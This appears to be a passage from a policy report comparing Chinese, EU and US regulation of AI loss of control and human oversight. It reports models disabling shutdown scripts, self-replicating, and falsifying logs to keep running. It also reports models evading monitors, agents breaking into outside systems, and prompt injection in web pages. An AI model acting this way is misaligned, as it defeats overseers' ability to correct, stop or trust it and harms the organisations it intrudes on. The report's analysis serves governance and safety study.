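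CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, was unsure how far regulators could enforce its stricter parts, given the fast pace of competition and model releases among Chinese companies. Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and journalism, say the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety of information content.

### The Cybersecurity Law and AI emergencies

In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law, adding Article 20, which commits the government to support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found no new binding duties for developers in the article. The amendment also raised penalties for cybersecurity violations from January 2026. This may matter more to a chatbot company than Article 20, because the 2023 measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law for some of their penalties.

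In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review that do apply to laboratory research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", and Concordia AI noted that the final text dropped this phrase. The measures' effect will depend on standards that other bodies have yet to write, including those for assessing ethical risk.

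TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, advise companies that provide AI services on three types of incident: harmful content, data security failures, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest of the four levels includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the second-highest includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies should prepare response teams and hold drills, and in an emergency they may need to suspend the service, retrain the model and notify regulators.

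The guidelines do not mention loss of control. If a model disabled its own shutdown script but leaked nothing and damaged no outside system, its operator would struggle to classify the incident as any of the three types. The operator would still have a response team and know which regulator to contact.

### Agents

"Agent" has two meanings in China's recent rules. In consumer apps it often means a character that a user has designed to talk to. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued binding measures, effective 15 July, on services that offer continuous emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that, in response, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the country's main chatbot apps, announced that they would switch off their custom agents by that date. Tencent had removed a similar feature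 in June, and users protested about losing their chat histories.

An earlier draft of these measures required a person to take over the conversation in a dangerous situation, for example when a user spoke of suicide. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI saw this change as part of a wider softening of requirements that companies would have found difficult to meet at scale. The duty to intervene protects vulnerable users from being harmed by a conversation, but it does not help anyone stop a system that is acting on its own.

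For agents that carry out tasks, China has so far relied on warnings and planned standards. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026, prompted this response. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title played on the agent's nickname. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", as AI Safety in China reported.

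TC260's report on agents, which recommended limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, also proposed eight new standards. Six are priorities for the next year or two, beginning with a general security framework for agents. These standards could require companies to show that they follow the recommendations. Until then, the idea that people should keep the final decision rests on guidance such as the AI Safety Governance Framework. Neither the 2023 measures nor the standard for generative services requires developers to leave decisions to the user or to let the user interrupt an agent.

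### Open weights and the proposed export controls

The rules for chatbots are written for services run by a company, but once the Hangzhou company has published its model's weights, other people can run the model themselves. To keep some control over models that run on a user's own device, the national standard requires providers to send security patches and new keyword lists whenever the device goes online. Someone who has downloaded only the weights can run the model without these updates.

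Chinese law has nevertheless been lenient towards open release. Chinese legal experts, with colleagues from Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the rules favour innovation because they concentrate on services and exempt research and open-sourcing. They advised more caution with frontier models because misuse could pose "extreme risks".

Commercial interests help explain this leniency. Open release brings Chinese start-ups attention, investment and talent, as Tech Policy Press explained, and it suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Developers also argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence, according to The Straits Times. But the same models can help attackers. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, described Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos. According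 to the Trivium China Podcast, the government is trying to balance competitiveness, cybersecurity and controllability.

Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models and sort them into three tiers by how capable they are and how easily they can spread. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may adopt some form of "tiered governance".

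In July 2026 officials discussed export restrictions with AI companies, possibly including restrictions on open-weight models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would restrict open release less than those talks suggested. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they also include models trained on key sensitive state data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

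Other large models would need an export licence if they met any one of several conditions. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three: training that used at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. An agent could qualify by reliably breaking a task into 20 or more steps, coordinating 60 agents at once, or choosing correctly among 200 outside tools. These unusually concrete measures of an agent's abilities would govern whether a company may export the technology, not whether it is safe to use in China.

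What counts as an export depends on how the technology travels. Suppose the Hangzhou company has a restricted model and a bank in Brazil wants to use it. The two Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, set out the ministry's answers, which would apply as follows:

- If the bank uses the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, the controls do not apply.
- If the company installs the model on the bank's own servers, it needs a licence.
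- If the company installs the model on its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk "relatively controllable".
- If the company publishes the model as open source, it can also get an automatic licence, and technology already in the public domain falls outside the controls.

The last of these is the only one the company could never reverse, yet permission for it is among the easiest to get. The draft would therefore do little to stop dangerous weights from spreading, but more to keep unpublished technology and its owners in China. It would restrict Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 but not the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, even though both models exceed two trillion parameters. The draft follows the case of Manus, an agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April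 2026.

The ministry nonetheless justified the draft in terms of loss of control. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the state broadcaster's text of the ministry's answers, gives one aim as keeping AI "safe and controllable" and always under human control. In an earlier answer, the spokesperson spoke of guarding against technology's 失控 (loss of control) and improper spread. That answer covered biomedicine and solar panels as well as AI, so 失控 there means that the state loses control of a technology, not that the technology resists its operator. The catalogue was still a draft in early December, but since 16 October exporters have had to register before exporting anything on the list.

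### How Chinese developers and laboratories test for loss of control

The law does not require tests for loss of control, but Chinese developers, academics and state laboratories have run them voluntarily. The Shanghai AI Laboratory put AI agents into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a cut in their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models it tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten frontier models on tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Both experiments used situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so the results show what the models can do but are weak evidence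 of how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

CAICT, the state think tank that had ranked loss of control "medium-low", added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. In its first results, agents that run on personal devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks.

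Concordia AI runs the most regular public monitoring of frontier models in China. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. AI Safety in China reported that by August Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain some of the rise. Even so, neither report suggests that developers were getting better at preventing loss of control as their models became more capable.

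DeepSeek has gone further than the law requires by paying Concordia AI for an outside evaluation, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. This is better than a company evaluating itself, but it still depends on DeepSeek choosing to commission the evaluation.

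### Censorship and the uses of the filing system

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that Western researchers misread the Chinese rules when they see a shared concern with safety. In his view, China's official concept of AI safety puts the party's political security first. He points to sample questions sold as a supplement to the national standard and partly written by a body that helped draft the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research and public art count as possible terrorism or extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's recommended some along with official initiatives.

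A few questions to three models prove little about how often such answers occur. The sample questions are stronger evidence, because they show how broadly the standard's categories can be interpreted. As written, only three of the 31 risks protect the state directly, but a censor who can classify a painting as extremism can use other categories for that purpose too.

*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) adds that these controls still affect open-weight models when they are used abroad. It cites a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model, which repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The party has no control over who runs such a model, but its earlier control over the training still shapes the answers.

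Defenders of the system can accept most of this and still argue that its procedures are useful. Chinese companies already have to test a model before launch, meet a pass mark, test again after important updates and report problems to a regulator. Regulators could add questions about deception or dangerous capabilities without creating a new procedure. AI Safety in China similarly argues that the emergency guidelines build a capacity to respond that could later be used for frontier risks.

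The reply is convincing for misuse, because a tester can ask a chatbot for help with a weapon and grade the answer. It is weaker for loss of control, because testers would have to watch an agent act over many steps in an environment it does not recognise as a test. A pass mark of 90 percent is tolerable for offensive or inaccurate answers but would be far too low for attempts to escape. Regulators would also have to extend the rules to models that companies use only internally, which the 2023 measures exempt.

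## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats control mainly as one person's power over one system. That person usually works for the organisation that uses the system, and their oversight is meant to protect the people the system affects, such as patients and applicants for jobs or loans. China's rules for generative services contain no comparable duty of oversight.

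The duty covers only systems that the Act calls "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or remote biometric identification. The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

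A company cannot avoid a high-risk classification for its AI system by having an employee approve each result. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect" on classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that this is because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The provider and deployer must ensure oversight because the system is high-risk.

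### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 of the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for example when a manager uses a hiring tool to decide whom to lay off.

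The same paragraph treats oversight as particularly important for catching risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity among these requirements.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale. It builds some into the system where technically feasible and leaves others for the deployer to carry out.

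Paragraph 4 sets out what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
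- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider must enable overseers to do these things, but nothing in the paragraph obliges overseers to look at every output or to override a bad one.

The last ability depends on the system stopping when somebody presses the button. According to industry reports cited in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, some models have disabled their own shutdown scripts. Such a model would plainly fail this requirement, but Article 14 would apply only if the model were part of a high-risk system, and an agent that writes ordinary software usually would not be. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models deal more directly with the danger of a model preventing its own shutdown.

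Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. No other part of Article 14 requires a human to check each result before anyone acts on it.

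The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the second check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the check where a mistake may harm the person most. Under Article 26, police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect still generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision that harms someone legally based on the system's output alone.

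### A hiring system, from sale to use

If a software company sells a supermarket chain a system that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that the provider supplies the basic tools for oversight and the deployer then assigns people to oversee the system.

Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a company has to work out how a recruiter could supervise the ranking. It might display the factors behind each score, let the recruiter move an applicant up or down, and add a control that suspends ranking without losing any applications. Its instructions might also tell customers to check a random sample of rejected applicants, since only they can do this.

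The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the supermarket, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The supermarket would therefore need a recruiter who understands the ranking and is allowed to overrule it. It must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure any data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If existing employees are also subject to the system, the supermarket must tell them and their representatives before using it.

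Suppose the recruiter notices that the system consistently ranks women below equally qualified men. She can reverse the rankings but cannot repair the model, which is up to the software company. If the supermarket has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. The supermarket would then have to report it immediately, first to the provider.

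Data Protection Report points out that the supermarket would also take on the provider's duties if it put its own brand on the system or built its own agent to sift CVs. Many companies can now build such an agent from a general-purpose model, so the clear division between seller and user may not last.

### The revised timetable and the missing standard

The AI Act is in force, but as of December 2026 nobody yet has to comply with Articles 14 and 26. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to the dates below.

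| System | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market when the duties begin | Only after a significant change in design |

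The rule in the last row could matter for a long time. According to the European Union's explanation, if one unit is lawfully on the market before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that sold its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without meeting Article 14, and its customers would appear to be exempt from Article 26. Software rarely stays the same for years, so much will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

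The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it made other changes that affect it. For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. AI in machinery now falls under the machinery regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent rules to that regulation by August 2028.

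The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Under Article 26, the people who oversee high-risk systems will still need "the necessary competence", but only from December 2027.

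EU lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to unprepared national authorities and late technical standards. The standards are supposed to supply details that Article 14 does not specify, such as how quickly a stop button must work or how a provider should test whether people over-rely on its system. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. By then, the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others, including the one on oversight, were still in development.

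The oversight standard exists as a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. Because CEN and CENELEC (2025) had agreed to speed up the work, a draft that wins the vote at this stage can be published without a further formal vote. The Commission must then check the text against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to comply only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

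The draft turns Article 14 into engineering requirements, as its table of contents shows. DIN lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing a system to a safe state. Oversight can be continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, or review afterwards. One clause covers cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time, as might happen with a system that acts within milliseconds. Another covers testing for automation bias, though the two clauses on that subject together take up less than a page.

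### Whether overseers catch the errors

The Act gives people the power to correct an AI system, but they might not use that power. In the data-labelling experiment from the *International AI Safety Report*, participants corrected the AI less often when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Article 14 addresses automation bias more directly than the effort of making corrections. A warning about automation bias might make an enthusiast more careful, but it does nothing about a form that takes two minutes to fill in for each correction. A provider could remove that obstacle, and the general requirement for suitable "human-machine interface tools" gives regulators some basis for insisting on it. The experiment shows that the design of the task matters, but not what proportion of errors a trained recruiter would catch, since labelling data is a different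 task and the participants were not professionals answerable for someone's job application.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of it, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and how her manager reacts when she slows things down. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers "necessary support", but also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. In the supermarket example, spending three minutes on each of the 2,000 applications would take 100 hours, and the supermarket presumably bought the system to avoid that work. A recruiter with less time would probably check only the shortlist, and so would never see a good applicant whom the system had wrongly placed near the bottom.

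Others doubt that deployers will find competent overseers. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a critic who says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how a model reached its result. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies asked to document competent oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who is responsible but not whether that person could recognise a bad ranking. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works.

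The lack of evidence that human oversight works is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but it is a weaker criticism of the Act, which also sets other requirements. An inaccurate or badly documented system would breach those however diligent its overseer was. The Act also names automation bias, the main weakness of human oversight, which is unusual for a statute and gives regulators something to test.

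An overseer can also be useful without catching most individual errors. A recruiter who misses a hundred wrong rankings may still notice that nobody over 50 has reached the shortlist in months. The oversight duty also means that somebody has the authority to review and reverse a rejection when an applicant complains. Without it, an employer could leave nobody with that authority. These are good reasons to keep Article 14, but not to let a provider sell a less accurate system because a human will be watching. Regulators could learn which systems people can supervise by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers find. The draft standard's clause on testing would be a natural place to require this.

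### Military, national security and research uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems when they are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who is acting, so it also covers a private contractor running a targeting system for an army. Because the purpose must be exclusively one of these, if a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a police force, the police use can still be high-risk. The Act leaves human control of weapons to other law and to international talks.

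The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory therefore does not have to provide the human oversight required by Article 14 for a hiring agent that exists only in its own test environment. China's 2023 measures similarly exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

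## Loss of control in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but its rules for general-purpose models have applied to developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These rules cover the models underneath products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They make the developer responsible for finding out whether people could lose control of a model, which a recruiter or doctor overseeing a single system could not do.

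### How the Act reaches the most capable models

The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", which Article 3 of the Act defines as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example when a flaw in one model spreads to the products built on it.

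*Recital 111* attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". Because these are hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a substitute. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would exceed this in under twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not pose such risk. China's draft export controls use a threshold ten times higher to decide which models need an export licence.

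Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

*Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that evaluation is particularly important before a model first goes on the market.

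Article 55 does not specify which risks count as systemic. The Act refers to control in *Recital 110*, part of its preamble. According to the recital, international approaches had identified a need to watch for misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", wording that echoes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The Act left it to a code of practice to turn the phrase into something developers can test.

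### What the Code means by loss of control

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks. One is loss of control. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

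The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". It omits the *International AI Safety Report*'s condition that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, although Yoshua Bengio led that report and was one of the chairs who led the Code's drafting. A model that sometimes ignored a shutdown command would meet the Code's definition even if an engineer could always cut the power a minute later. The difference makes sense because the Code is meant to make developers look for the danger early, while the report describes the disaster itself.

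The chapter also lists possible sources of systemic risk for developers to consider. Some are capabilities of the model, such as acting autonomously, planning far ahead, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research. Others are tendencies, which the Code calls "propensities", such as misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning disregard for duties that the law would impose on a person in the same position. Developers must also consider the model's circumstances, such as which tools it can use and how closely people supervise it.

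A model could have all of these capabilities and no tendency to misuse them, so a developer has to examine both. Tendencies are harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test ends. Samwald and colleagues count this as deception and require evaluators to minimise the risk of it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reported much the same behaviour fourteen months later. Both documents reflect the same concern, but the Chinese framework is guidance, while the Code is one way for developers to meet a binding duty.

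### From risk threshold to release

A company that signs the code first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. For loss of control, the framework must divide the risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next tier. The code requires tiers for the four risks it names, including loss of control, but lets a company use different criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

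The company then works out how the model could cause harm, tests it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares this estimate with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it.

For example, a developer might set its next tier at evading the company's own monitoring in more than 5 percent of test runs. A new model that does so in 4 percent is below that threshold, but the developer must also leave a margin for tests that understate what the model can do and for safeguards that may fail. This model would pass with a margin of half a percentage point but fail with a margin of two. The developer chooses both the tier and the margin, although it has to justify them.

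One developer's framework from November 2025 shows how companies meet this duty on paper. It adopts the Code's four risks as its main categories and covers models that the company develops, sells or uses itself. It sets out how the company decides when a risk becomes unacceptable, what safeguards should follow and who is accountable. The framework has the structure that the Code requires, but a company can follow that structure and still set its risk tiers too high.

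By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally have given a report explaining why the risks are acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe. If the company searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators, it may go ahead without them but must take the added uncertainty into account.

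The company must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The US government could in principle classify an American developer's most alarming results, and the AI Office would then have to judge the model without them.

The Code's condition for proceeding also applies to development and internal use, so it covers more of what happens inside laboratories than China's 2023 rules on generative AI do. However, it demands less at these stages. A company must complete a full assessment before release, but during development it can run lighter, automated tests at points it has chosen in advance. The legal basis for covering development is also weaker, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

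### Serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to, and is counted from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
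| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days after that.

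Loss of control is not on this list of harms. If a model disabled its own shutdown script in a laboratory without breaking into any system or hurting anyone, the episode would count as a near miss at most under the Code. The developer might have to reassess the model and update its report, but none of the deadlines above would apply. This omission is odd because the Code requires developers to look for this behaviour, and near misses are the best evidence regulators could get before a disaster. China's emergency guidelines have a similar gap.

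The word "serious" is also open to interpretation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. Later that month, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. An attack on a repository that programmers rely on looks at least as serious as unwanted messages on a wiki, and the Code explicitly includes cyberattacks among the breaches that must be reported within five days.

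### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the companies that have not signed.

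Companies that do not sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office by other means that they comply. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The absence of Chinese companies from the Code's signatories matters most for their open-weight models. An order to withdraw such a model from the EU market would not affect copies already downloaded, so the AI Office benefits most from seeing a risk assessment before release for these models. A developer that has not signed the Code has not promised to follow its procedure for producing one.

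### Enforcement since August 2026

When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed loss of human control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies that give misleading answers or refuse access to a model.

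The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how much attention loss of control is getting.

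The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A spokesman told the companies to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both received requests about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and another incident from the summer, in which an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must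 remain under human direction, oversight and control", wording that Xi Jinping could have used almost unchanged.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases at all. The exclusion for models still in development is an obvious reason for doubt, at least where the model had not yet gone on sale. If the exclusion applies, the Act would be weakest during testing, when developers give unfinished models difficult tasks and sometimes remove their safeguards.

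As of 5 December 2026, the AI Office had not publicly opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. It may do so in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, each company decides how much risk of losing control is acceptable, then judges whether its own model is below that level. A company racing its competitors has a reason to set the level high and to judge its model leniently. It also has wide latitude to do so because, according to Apollo Research, policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of what loss of control is. Two companies could measure entirely different things and both call the result a loss-of-control tier, leaving the AI Office with no way to compare them.

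A company that signs the Code does not have the final say on its own safety framework. It must justify its risk tiers in the framework and give the AI Office the full document within five business days of approving it. Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can find that a company followed its framework and still broke the law. This is an advance on the voluntary safety policies that several developers already had. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the new frameworks resemble those policies, but a company could loosen a voluntary policy without answering to a regulator.

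The reply is stronger in law than in practice. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it has to check the work of companies that know their models far better than it does. Its publicly known requests concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and it has not announced rejecting any company's threshold. The expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic might not settle the matter, since they could be decided on how the companies secured their tests or whether the Act applies to them.

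The AI Office would still be wrong to set one threshold for all developers now. Nobody knows what rate of evading a monitor is safe, and an official number would give a guess the force of law. The AI Office could instead require all developers to run some of the same tests and report the results in the same form. Developers would set their own thresholds for now, but the reports would show whose were far higher than the rest.

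## US federal policy from 2023 to 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to keep advanced AI under human control. Federal policy consists mainly of presidential orders, which the next president can revoke. Joe Biden's main order on AI, in 2023, listed evasion of human control among the dangers of advanced models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal policy largely stopped addressing that danger. It partly resumed doing so in the autumn of 2026, after American models had broken into other organisations' computers.

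### Executive Order 14110

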